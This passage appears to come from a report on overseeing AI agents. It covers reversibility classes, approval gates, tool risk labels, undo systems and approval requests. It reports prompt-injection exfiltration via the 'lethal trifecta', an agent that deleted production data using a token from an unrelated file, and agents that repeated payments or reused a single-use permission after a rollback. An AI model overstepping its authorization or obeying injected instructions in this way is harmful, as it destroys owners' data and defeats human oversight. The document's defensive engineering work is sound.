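Matching two records can't reveal an action that is missing from both. If the firm's agent pasted a document into a form on a public website, the mail gateway wouldn't record it. The website's owner might have a copy, but the auditor wouldn't know to ask for it. Oathpost has the same limitation. Shaw assumes that every call passes through the decision point, but *guardscope* (2026) notes that agents have more ways to act than tool calls.

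Sardianos and colleagues propose that, before an agent starts work, whoever deploys it publish a signed list of the routes that are monitored and the known routes that are not. An investigator could then tell evidence that has gone missing from evidence that nobody planned to collect. The list can't include routes that nobody has thought of, so for those the owner has to rely on limits to the agent's network access and credentials.

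## Which actions count as irreversible

Even with a complete log, an agent's owner has to decide which actions should wait for a person's approval. The usual test is whether an action is irreversible, meaning that nobody can restore the earlier state with the authority and means at hand. Whether a command is reversible can therefore vary from person to person and change over time.

### Irreversible for whom, and from when

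The PocketOS deletion was irreversible for Crane but not for Railway, which had off-site copies. The same command would have destroyed nothing of value in a test environment. A deletion made through Railway's dashboard would have stayed reversible for 48 hours. Whether an action is irreversible therefore depends on who is acting, with what authority, on which system and by what deadline.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring a state exactly:

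- Someone recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever is acting can already write that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose the kitchen shop's agent enters the price of a kettle as $3.80 instead of $38.00. All three conditions hold if the shop's system keeps old prices, the agent has permission to change the price back, and the page is still hidden from customers. If the page is live and a customer buys the kettle for $3.80, the third condition fails. An audit log that recorded the old price meets the first condition, but it doesn't give anyone permission to change the price back, and it can't cancel the customer's order.

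### Restoration, compensation and severity

If exact restoration is impossible, the shop may still be able to compensate, meaning offset the effect with a later action. It can honour the $3.80 order and bear the loss, or cancel it and send a voucher.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes. Some actions change nothing, which the paper calls idempotent. An action is reversible if it has an inverse that restores the world to how it was before. It is compensable if it has no inverse but a later action leads to an acceptable state, as when someone cancels a ticket for a fee. It is irreversible if compensation is impossible or far too expensive. The paper studies users who change their instructions while the agent is working. If the new instruction conflicts with a compensable action already taken, some loss is unavoidable. If it conflicts with an irreversible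 one, the agent can't fully satisfy it. These results follow almost directly from the definitions, but they imply that reducing the losses takes better tools, such as a booking system that allows cancellation, rather than a better model.

The two papers classify sent emails differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the agent can delete the stored message, because the recipient may already have read it. Zhai and colleagues' label is more useful for an email with the wrong delivery date, but not for one with the customer list attached, because a correction can't undo the disclosure. A shop deciding what needs approval therefore has to consider the email's content and recipient as well as the tool.

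Reversibility also differs from severity, which is how much harm an action does. The shop's agent could produce any combination of the two.

| | Minor harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | It renames a draft product page. | It sets the stock of every product to zero. A saved copy restores the figures in a minute, but the shop sells nothing until somebody notices. |
| Irreversible | It misspells a customer's name in an email. | It emails the customer list to a stranger. |

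### The value of keeping an option open

Economists have a precise argument for extra caution before irreversible steps. It goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it with two periods. An owner can preserve a piece of land or develop it, and development is permanent. Nobody knows whether preservation or development will be worth more in the second period, but everyone will know by the time it starts.

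Let B₂(0, θ) be the second-period benefit of preserved land and B₂(1, θ) that of developed land, where θ stands for whatever is still unknown. An owner who waits can choose the better of the two once θ is known. An owner who ignores the chance to learn simply picks the one with the higher average. The difference is the option value:

E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

E means the expected value, or average over possible outcomes. The difference is never negative, because choosing after learning is on average at least as good as choosing before. The argument holds even if the owner doesn't dislike risk.

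Suppose the shop's agent proposes to delete a table of old orders, which would save $50 in storage. There is a one in ten chance that the tax office will ask for the table, which would then be worth $400. Keeping it is worth $40 on average and deleting it is worth $50, so the agent would delete it today. But the accountant can find out tomorrow whether the tax office wants it. If the shop waits, nine times in ten it deletes the table and saves $50, and one time in ten it keeps something worth $400. That averages $85, so the option to wait is worth $35 more than deleting today, before subtracting the cost of a day's storage and a few minutes of the accountant's time.

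Postponing an irreversible action has option value only if somebody learns something during the wait. Fisher notes that postponing would otherwise gain nothing, and the OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a necessary element, along with uncertainty and irreversibility. An approval request therefore has no option value if the reviewer neither knows nor finds out anything that the agent didn't take into account.

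*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2018), which predates today's language-model agents, proposes a measure of how easily an agent can get from its current state to another. This is the highest expected value of γᴺ that any course of action achieves, where N is the number of steps needed and γ is just below 1. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away scores 0.73 and an unreachable one scores 0. The agent receives a penalty for making states less reachable than they would otherwise have been. The method requires a model of which states lead to which, and nobody has one that covers a shop's database, mail server and bank. Designers of today's tool-using agents mostly rely on people to declare what each tool does and how to undo it.

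### Five classes of tool call

Waghmare and Sufi sort calls into five classes and suggest a policy for each.

| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions for exact restoration hold | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
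| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access rights, credentials and availability | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act without explicit authorization |

Applied to ten actions of the shop's agent, the classes might come out as follows.

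| Action | Circumstances | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Read order 4417 | Any | R0 |
| Fetch a kettle manual from the web | Ordinary web address | R0 |
| | Address that contains a customer's details | R4 |
| Save a draft reply | Only staff can see it | R1 |
| Change a price, with the old one on record | Hidden page | R1 |
| | Live page, where a customer may order at once | R2 |
| Order 200 boxes | The supplier cancels for $5 until 6 p.m. | R2 |
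| | After 6 p.m. the supplier has to agree to cancel | R3 |
| Refund $38 to a card | The customer would have to agree to pay it back | R3 |
| Give a supplier access to the stock database | Any | R3 |
| Email a customer | Any | R4 |
| Return the website's code to an earlier version with "git reset --hard" | All work committed, so Git keeps the newer version for some weeks | R1 |
| | Uncommitted edits, which Git has never saved | R4 |
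| Delete the table of orders | The owner has a full backup in a separate account | R3 |
| | No backup outside the database | R4 |

The deletion stays above R1 despite the backup in a separate account. The agent can't reach the backup, which keeps it safe but also means the agent can't restore the table without the owner.

Waghmare and Sufi's software classifies each tool by the broadest effect it could have, then applies rules that lower the class for narrower uses. The shop's database tool accepts any command, so it would start at R4, but a rule could lower it to R0 for a simple query that counts last week's orders. Such a rule has to describe a specific safe form of command. Checking that the command begins with SELECT, the word that opens a database query, isn't enough, because a query can call a function that changes data. A call that matches no rule keeps the tool's original class, and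 an unknown tool gets R4.

The owner can also lower a class by having the system save a copy before the call. The software then requires confirmation that the copy exists, and applies the original class if it gets none. The software does not make the copy or check that the copy is complete. No setting can lower the class of a disclosure.

The software gave the expected class in all 738 of Waghmare and Sufi's rule checks. The expected answers came from the same rules the software uses, so this confirms that it follows the rules but not that the rules are right.

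### Labels from the people who make the tools

The people who wrote a tool usually know best what it does. The Model Context Protocol lets them attach four labels to each tool. The standard's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes them:

- Read-only: the tool doesn't change anything.
- Destructive: its changes may delete or overwrite something, rather than only add to it.
- Idempotent: repeating the call with the same arguments is safe.
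- Open-world: the tool deals with outside systems or people.

If a label is missing, the program that connects the agent to the tool should assume that the tool makes changes, may be destructive, isn't safe to repeat and interacts with outside systems. Many tools have no labels at all, and programs differ in how strictly they apply these defaults. Developers who use the labels do so mostly to decide when to ask for confirmation.

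A tool's maker can also lie, for instance by marking a tool that deletes files as read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the creators of the Model Context Protocol, asked during the original review how a program could use a label it can't trust. As a compromise, the standard calls every label a hint, and its specification requires programs to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Because the labels don't enforce anything, an owner who wants to guarantee that a tool can't send data out needs network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment for running the tool.

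A fixed label also can't distinguish between two uses of one tool. The shop's database tool has the same labels whether the agent counts orders or deletes them. An interest group of the Model Context Protocol project is considering labels that a tool would supply at run time.

Tools that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. An agent can leak private data through prompt injection if it has what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The shop's agent has all three, because it can read orders, reads whatever customers write and can send email. Reading an order may therefore be the first step of an irreversible disclosure.

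### A registry of 536 tools

An owner can use a registry in which someone else has classified many tools in the same way, instead of relying on each tool's maker. Waghmare and Sufi built one for 536 tools on 20 servers, with AI assistance. They labelled 333 tools R0 (read-only, 62.1%), 31 R1 (5.8%), 18 R2 (3.4%), 39 R3 (7.3%) and 115 R4 (irreversible, 21.5%). R4 tools make up over half of the 203 that do more than read.

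They then compared the registry with the makers' labels for the 481 tools whose labels were comparable. They mapped read-only tools to R0, other open-world tools to R4, and the rest to R3 if destructive or R1 if not. The result differed from the registry for 118 tools, or 24.5%. The makers' labels were stricter for 85 of these and more lenient for 33.

If an agent must ask for approval before using any tool rated R2 or higher, the registry and the makers' labels disagree on whether it should ask for approval for 61 tools. Using the labels instead of the registry would add an approval request for 41 of these tools and remove one for the other 20. Ten tools that the registry rates R4 were rated R0 under the labels because their makers had marked them read-only. No combination of the four labels can show that an action is compensable, so the labels gave all 13 compensable tools in the comparison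 the wrong rating, judged against the registry.

The registry is itself a draft, so these differences don't show which source is right. Sufi reviewed 150 of its entries and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The two mostly agreed at the extremes, on 28 of 34 R0 tools and 30 of 34 R4 tools. But of the 31 tools the registry labelled R1, Sufi left one in that class and moved the other 30 to a class that requires approval. Some of the disagreements were about whether an outsider might see the change and who could undo it.

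The review was not independent either, because Sufi is one of the registry's two authors and, for 139 of the ratings, approved an AI system's proposals in batches. The sample also deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, so the match rate of about 51% is weak evidence about the whole registry. The R1 result is still a good reason for an owner to test any claim that a tool's effects are restorable, especially as a Git undo command failed to restore everything in Waghmare and Sufi's own experiments.

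### Judging each call as it arises

A registry can't list every button on every website, so Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that controls a web browser, combines fixed labels with a model's judgment. The developer marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic-UI*). The system asks the user before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but scrolls without asking. Clicking a button is marked "maybe" because it could open the next page or place an order, so a second language model looks at the proposed click and decides whether to ask the user.

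POLAR searches for a way back before it lets the agent act. A person first writes down how each tool's effects could be reversed. The software combines these notes with the current state of the system, builds a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed call, and scores each step from 0 to 1. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use five kinds of relation:

| What the notes say about the tool | Score of the step |
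|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses it | w |
| It is reversible within a limit, such as a deadline | w if the limit holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it at a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| It permanently uses something up | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here w, at most 1, is how confident the person is in the note, and the loss is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A sequence gets the score of its weakest step. Suppose the shop's agent wants to mark an order as shipped and book a courier. It can change the status back, with w = 0.95. It can also cancel the courier for a fee, with w = 0.9 and a loss of 0.3, so that step scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63, which is also the score for the sequence. In the tests, POLAR rejected anything below 0.80, so it would reject this plan and report the courier booking as the reason.

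Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, and measured task reward, the benchmark's score for completing tasks correctly. For the airline, the average reward rose by 0.11 to 0.18 with four of the models but fell with the two that had done best without POLAR. For the retailer, it fell with five of the six models, in one case from 0.455 to 0.213. It rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company.

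These rewards don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented, and the gains may have come from blocking more calls rather than from the search itself. The tested version also refuses calls outright, so a customer who wants an expensive cancellation can't get it, whereas an approval gate would let someone approve it. POLAR has a mode that asks for confirmation, but Kang and colleagues have no comparable results for it. They also warn that a sequence found by the search is a hypothesis about recovery, not proof that recovery would work.

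The automated reviewer in Claude Code applies a broader test than reversibility. It has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions, which Anthropic divides into four groups:

- Destroying or leaking data, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or sending internal data outside.
- Weakening security, such as disabling logs or installing a key that would let someone back in later.
- Trusting things without good reason, such as running code from an unknown source or searching for usable credentials.
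- Bypassing review or affecting other people, such as releasing software to customers or changing a shared job that the agent didn't create.

Only the first group is mainly about permanent loss. An owner can remove a back-door key or stop the new version of a shared job, but by then someone may already have used the key or relied on the job.

The reviewer also checks what the user authorized, and treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, the rules would stop an agent told to "clean up old branches" from deleting branches on a shared server, because the request is vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only local copies. The reviewer is also instructed to judge the real effect of a command, including the effect of any script it runs that the agent wrote earlier, so that a harmless-looking command can't hide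 a deletion.

### How many pauses the classes produce

Waghmare and Sufi tested how a policy based on reversibility would work in practice by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in what an agent reads, and τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Kang and colleagues also used. For each run, they counted the calls at which a given policy would have asked a person for approval.

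The main policy paused calls in R2 to R4 and added a "session guard" against the lethal trifecta. Once the agent had read data, the guard treated any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination was on an approved list. The planted attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could link the success to a particular action.

| Policy | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Pauses in 1,209 harmless runs |
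|---|---|---|
| Pause only high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Pause every action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Treat web reading as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard caught 11 more attacks than the simple rule of pausing every change, but it also paused harmless actions nine more times. All 11 attacks came from tasks in a simulated workplace chat, and the guard caught them only because it counts fetching a web address as a possible disclosure, since an agent can put stolen data into the address itself. When the researchers counted fetches as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18 attacks, the same number as the simple rule. A simple rule that also treated fetches as possible disclosures might therefore have done just as well.

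The classes didn't reduce the number of pauses either. With the session guard, more than one in five of the 8,761 calls in harmless runs would have needed approval. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a pause. The replay also can't show whether a person would have refused the 29 attack actions, or what the agent would have done after a refusal.

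Truly irreversible actions seem to be much rarer in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its API in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified 0.8% of them as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would take about 80 irreversible ones.

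This figure is much lower than the 21.5% of tools in R4, partly because it counts calls instead of tools. Agents make many small edits and lookups for each email they send. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where most work is easy to undo. A support agent that mostly answers customers would have a higher share. For privacy reasons, Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand. It also couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

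### Disagreement over what is risky

Reviewers may disagree about whether an action is too risky to run without human approval, even when they have a full description of it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Each judged the same 125 actions of a programming agent. Turan chose mostly hard cases, such as installing an unfamiliar package or releasing code to a test system.

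Turan measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.52, usually described as moderate. The cautious and compliance reviewers agreed fairly well (0.71 on a similar measure for pairs), but the pragmatic reviewer agreed less with each of them (0.42 and 0.47). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe.

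The model was told to play reviewers with different attitudes, so some of the disagreement was built in, and the result doesn't measure how much real people disagree. Colleagues at one company might agree more. But companies do employ both cautious and pragmatic people, and the result illustrates how much could depend on who is on duty. The shop can reduce this dependence by agreeing on specific rules beforehand, such as an amount above which every refund needs approval. It should also be wary of any product advertised as detecting a certain percentage of "risky actions" unless it knows who decided which actions were risky.

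### Which actions merit sign-off

Irreversibility alone is a poor criterion for requiring approval. Under Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy for R4, the shop's agent would need explicit authorization to answer any customer, although answering customers is its job. They also say that reversibility doesn't replace judgments of severity or authorization. An irreversible action deserves a person's attention mainly when it could also do serious harm, reach many people or records, or go beyond what anyone clearly asked for.

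For the shop, this could mean the agent replies to a customer about their own order without asking, but needs approval to send the same text to 4,000 customers. It can refund $38 for a cracked kettle, but a $900 refund needs the manager's approval. A $38 refund that no customer requested also needs approval, because the agent may have misunderstood something or be following someone else's instructions. Deleting the table of orders always needs approval, even with a backup, because the shop can't trade until the owner restores the table. Changes to access rights also need approval, because they determine what the agent can do next.

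The clearest warning in the PocketOS case would have been the agent's doubtful authorization, since it used a token from an unrelated file. If the enforcement software covered direct web requests, a rule requiring approval for any credential not issued for the task would have stopped the deletion, even if nobody had predicted that the command was irreversible.

Clear authorization can also make a pause unnecessary. If the owner has just typed "delete the table orders_2023", asking again about that table adds little. But the approval covers only what the owner named. In the junctions case, approval would have covered the old test copy but not the live files that the script also reached. The software therefore needs to work out what a call will affect before it can tell whether anyone has authorized it.

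## Undoing an action instead of asking first

Many approval gates exist only because nobody could reverse a mistake. If the kitchen shop makes the agent's actions reversible, the agent can act at once and the staff can check the result afterwards. *GoEX* (2024) makes an early case for this approach, proposing software that carries out an agent's actions, lets the user undo them and limits the damage they can do.

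### Saving the earlier state

The most direct method is to save whatever the agent is about to change. *Parallax* (2026), a set of design principles for agents, requires this before every destructive action, in case a harmful one gets past the earlier checks.

An exact restoration requires a complete copy, and whoever restores it must be able to write it back. If the copying fails, the call must not go ahead. The agent must also be unable to delete the copy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that Git, which many programmers rely on, keeps a project's history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete or overwrite. Git also leaves out files outside the project and any that the user has told it to ignore.

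Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 207 of which described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the report made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% of the cases were at least partly unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. People are probably more likely to post about a mistake when they lose data, so the unrecoverable share of all such mistakes may be lower.

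For a price change, the shop's gateway could save the old price, $38.00, before it lets the agent write $3.80. The shop shouldn't rely on the database's own undo command. In Waghmare and Sufi's test, a database tool made each change permanent before it returned, so a later "rollback" command had nothing to cancel.

### Restored, but with something lost

Suppose the agent rewrites the kettle's product page at 9:00 and gets the capacity wrong. At 10:00 a colleague adds a safety warning to the same page. At 11:00 the owner notices the wrong capacity and restores the copy saved at 8:59. This removes the safety warning, but a simple check would report success because the page matches the saved copy.

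Waghmare and Sufi studied this problem by testing three ways of restoring text files. The first puts back the whole saved copy. The second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and tries to remove only the agent's edit.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Whole copy | Only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
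|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

In a fourth scenario, the system could not save a copy, and it withheld the agent's edit every time. The tests covered four files in four scenarios under three policies, for a total of 48 observations. The results never differed between files, but the files differed only in their characters and line endings, so testing four shows little more than testing one would.

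The researchers also tested six tools for Git and SQLite, a small database system, in 16 scenarios, each run with two sets of text, for 32 observations. Two scenarios only read data. In five of the other 14, the undo removed the agent's change without losing anything. In three, a safeguard detected later work and left everything as it was. In the other six, the undo did nothing, restored the wrong state, left something behind or removed a colleague's work.

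In one of those six, the agent made a Git commit and a colleague added another on top of it. The command that undoes the latest commit then removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In another, the agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its exact starting state, but it also deleted the colleague's row. Undoing a commit made during a merge restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress.

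A conditional command worked better. In the shop's case, it would change the price back to $38.00 only if the price was still $3.80. These commands restored the old value even when a colleague had edited a different row, and did nothing when the colleague had changed the same row. The researchers picked scenarios to probe particular weaknesses, so six out of 14 is not a failure rate. The agent and the colleague also took turns in the tests, and simultaneous saves could cause further problems.

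An agent can't tell from the name of a "close tab" tool whether closing the tab will lose a draft. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into five kinds of editor in Chromium, Firefox and Safari, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab recovered an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved drafts in a rich-text editor, the kind with bold type and headings. When the page saved every edit in the browser's local storage, the full draft survived in all three. The researchers controlled the browsers in different ways, so the choice of browser may not explain the whole difference. The shop should have its own reply form save every edit, so that the browser's behaviour matters much less.

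### Deletion with a retention period

Software can also make deletion reversible by hiding the data at first and destroying it only after a set period. Railway's 48-hour delay for deletions through its dashboard worked this way.

The shop could give its agent a delete tool that renames the table orders_2023 and removes the agent's access to it. A separate job, running under an account the agent can't use, would permanently delete the table after 30 days. The shop would also have to block the real delete command in the agent's general database tool. Otherwise the agent could bypass the 30-day wait, as the PocketOS agent unintentionally bypassed Railway's delay.

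Someone has to notice the mistake before the recovery period ends. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% later and 8% not at all. Those who never noticed had mostly had their credentials silently copied in an attack. Thirty days would be enough for most deletions, but not for a table that only the accountant opens, once a year.

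Retention also costs money. If the shop keeps a full daily copy of its 20-gigabyte database for 30 days, it has to store 600 gigabytes, although storing only the changes would take less. An agent that deletes files because the disk is full frees no space until the retention period ends. Retained tables may also contain personal data that a customer has asked the shop to erase.

### Holding an action back

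A sender can cancel an email that is still waiting to go out, but cannot take it back after the customer has read it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that holds actions it cannot undo until the rest of a task has succeeded. In one example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. The bookings go through immediately because the software can cancel them. The software holds the email, and the agent receives only a notice that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, the software cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

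The researchers ran 500 trials in which the task failed and the email should not have gone out, 100 for each of five causes of failure, such as a timeout or a failed step.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |
| Return to a saved checkpoint and retry | 200 |
| Cancel or correct completed steps afterwards | 400 |
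| No protection | 500 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails in matching trials where the task succeeded. Two older techniques did as well as Atomix, but they needed more code for each tool. The 300 failures with a wrong label show that the results depend heavily on classifying the tool correctly.

The test measured whether the software discards an email after it has detected that the task failed, not whether anyone spots a bad email in a task that runs smoothly. If the shop's agent writes the wrong delivery date and nothing else goes wrong, Atomix will send the email unless somebody adds a separate check. A delay therefore protects the shop from such an error only if a person or a program checks the queue before the email goes out.

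The shop could hold replies for ten minutes and give staff a list of waiting messages with a cancel button. The agent must not be able to send email any other way or release messages early. This method suits actions that can wait and whose results the agent doesn't need for its next step. It can't guarantee that two held actions succeed together. If the software releases a refund and then the email about it, the refund may go through while the email fails, and Mohammadi and colleagues note that software at this level cannot prevent that.

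### Trial runs in a copy

It is often hard to tell a command's effects from its text, so another option is to run it on a copy of the agent's files and check the result. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines this with a queue for outgoing actions. The agent's commands change a working copy of its files, and its messages wait in an outbox. At the end of the task, the software checks the changes and messages together, then either applies the changes and releases the messages or discards everything.

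The combined check can catch harm that no single step reveals. For instance, an agent may read a log that contains a password, summarise it and post the summary to a chat channel, and each step looks routine. Chen and colleagues wrote 45 risky tasks involving this or similar harm. An unprotected agent caused the harm in all 45, stand-ins for existing defences prevented it in 14, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. The team built the tasks around the gaps Cordon was meant to close, so a perfect score was likely. Discarding the changes took a median of 4 milliseconds, but commands take longer to start when Cordon has to copy a larger folder.

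In one of the 45 tasks, which resembles the junctions case, a clean-up command stayed within its permitted folder but deleted far too many files. Cordon stopped it because the number exceeded a limit. In the junctions case, though, a trial run in a copy with the same links would have deleted the live files too, so a copy is safe only if nothing in it leads back to the original.

A copy of the shop's database is also a good place to try out a price update on 300 products, as long as it doesn't contain the live payment token or send real emails when an order changes.

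### A filesystem that keeps changes separate

Zhong and colleagues avoid the problem of links by placing their software, YoloFS, over a Linux computer's entire file system. Every file operation that the agent's commands perform passes through YoloFS, whichever path the command uses.

When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and shows it to the agent in place of the old one. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves the real file untouched. Renaming a file changes only an entry in a table, so even a very large file needs no copying. At the end, the user sees a list of all the changes and either commits them to the real files, which the agent can't do, or discards them.

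YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. If the agent finds something wrong, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can go back to them and the user can inspect them.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files in places such as the home directory. Suppose the shop's agent installs a website add-on that tries to read the key to the shop's server. The add-on waits while YoloFS asks the user about that file. The user's answer can apply once or become a rule.

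The researchers gave Claude Code 11 small projects in which a routine command also did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it saw the changes and accepted them. One script, for example, copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal. The real files were still intact, but they would have stayed that way only if the user noticed the problem in the final list, and the study did not test whether users would. The projects had just 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot.

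On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code asked the user an average of 0.4 questions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, while its success rate was 99% with YoloFS and 98% without. OpenAI's Codex, which restricts commands to a sandbox and asks when one needs to leave it, also averaged 0.4 questions and completed every task. These averages count only questions that make the agent wait. They exclude the final review that YoloFS requires, so the total reduction in human effort may be smaller.

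YoloFS added little delay. Reading and writing a large file took almost the same time as on an ordinary Linux file system. In a test based on real programming work, committing more than 100,000 files added 3.5 seconds. But YoloFS covers only files, so it would not hold back the shop agent's refunds or emails. It also relies on other tools to handle conflicts between changes made by several agents.

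### Chains of compensating actions

For refunds, bookings and orders with outside companies, the shop can often only compensate. In the saga pattern, which the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987, each step T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ of a task has a compensating action C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step T₄ fails, the software runs C₃, C₂ and C₁, in that order.

Suppose the shop's agent replaces the cracked kettle. T₁ reserves a new kettle, and C₁ releases it. T₂ books a courier, and C₂ cancels the booking for $4. T₃ emails the customer the delivery date and cannot really be undone, so it should come last, after every step that could fail. Zhai and colleagues also recommend deferring irreversible steps.

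*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the pattern to groups of agents. In its travel example, each flight, hotel and train booking has a matching cancellation, with any fee that applies. The software stores confirmation numbers, prices, cancellation deadlines and the links between bookings outside the model, because a model can lose track of such details in a long task. The tests provide little evidence about real cancellations, because they covered only four planning problems, such as rescheduling a family dinner after a flight delay, and no agent booked or cancelled anything.

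Compensation can also fail. Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail, including some compensating calls, in a simulation of retail customer service. A saga version completed at most 7% of the tasks without leftover effects, compared with 57% for Atomix and 53% for returning to a checkpoint. Few real systems fail that often, and the Atomix team wrote all the versions. Even so, the shop should send every failed compensation to a person. If the courier's website is down, the $4 cancellation has to wait, and cancelling may be impossible once the van has left.

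### Outside effects that survive a rollback

Many agent programs let the user return the agent to an earlier checkpoint. This restores the agent's own state but not the state of outside systems, such as a bank. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, had an agent make a payment through a simulated bank and then returned the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent paid again in all ten trials. It did not pay again in any of the ten trials in which it was not returned to the checkpoint.

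The bank checked for duplicate payments by comparing reference numbers, but the agent made up a new reference each time, so the second payment looked new. The idempotency keys described earlier have the same weakness if the model generates them. The shop's gateway should therefore create the key itself, for example from the order and complaint numbers, and keep a record of refunds that no rollback changes.

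A rollback can also restore an approval that the agent has already used. In the same study, the agent used a single-use permission to delete one customer's data. After it was returned to the checkpoint, it had the permission again and used it on another customer. This worked in both attempts when the service checked only that the permission was genuine. A service that kept its own list of used permissions refused every reuse. Zheng and colleagues also propose software that compares each call after a rollback with a log of earlier irreversible calls, but they have not tested it.

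### When undo can replace a gate

If an agent's actions can be undone, a reviewer can check a list of changed files afterwards instead of having to predict a command's effects beforehand. The shop could reasonably let its agent edit hidden product pages, retire old tables and change a separate copy of the website's code without asking, if it has tested that it can undo these changes.

Undoing an action fails when the harm happens before anyone can reverse it, such as when an agent emails the customer list to a stranger. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agent software state clearly when it can't undo something and offer the best alternative, such as a follow-up email. *Parallax* keeps human approval for irreversible actions on outside systems and requires saved copies for all other destructive actions.

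Even when changes can be undone, a person may still have to approve them. In YoloFS, somebody decides whether to commit the changes, so approval moves from the start of each command to the end of the task. The reviewer gets better information and fewer interruptions, but may face a list of 400 changed files. Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues measured how carefully people read such a list. A team that replaces approval of each command with a final review should therefore keep tasks small enough for someone to check properly.

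## How an approval request works

The kitchen shop can't undo a refund by itself, so the manager must approve every refund above $500. Suppose a customer writes that the espresso machine in order 4398 never worked, and the agent proposes to refund the full $900.

### The path of one request

At 14:02 the agent's call reaches the gateway, which checks with the policy decision point whether the refund may go ahead. The policy decision point returns "require approval". *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), an Internet-Draft on the messages between these two components, calls this verdict "propose". The gateway must not let the call through on this verdict, and must pass on the number of the approval request.

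Fixed rules should produce this verdict, because the same trick could mislead both the agent and a model that reads the same messages. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends such rules and allows a model's assessment only as an extra input that the rules check again.

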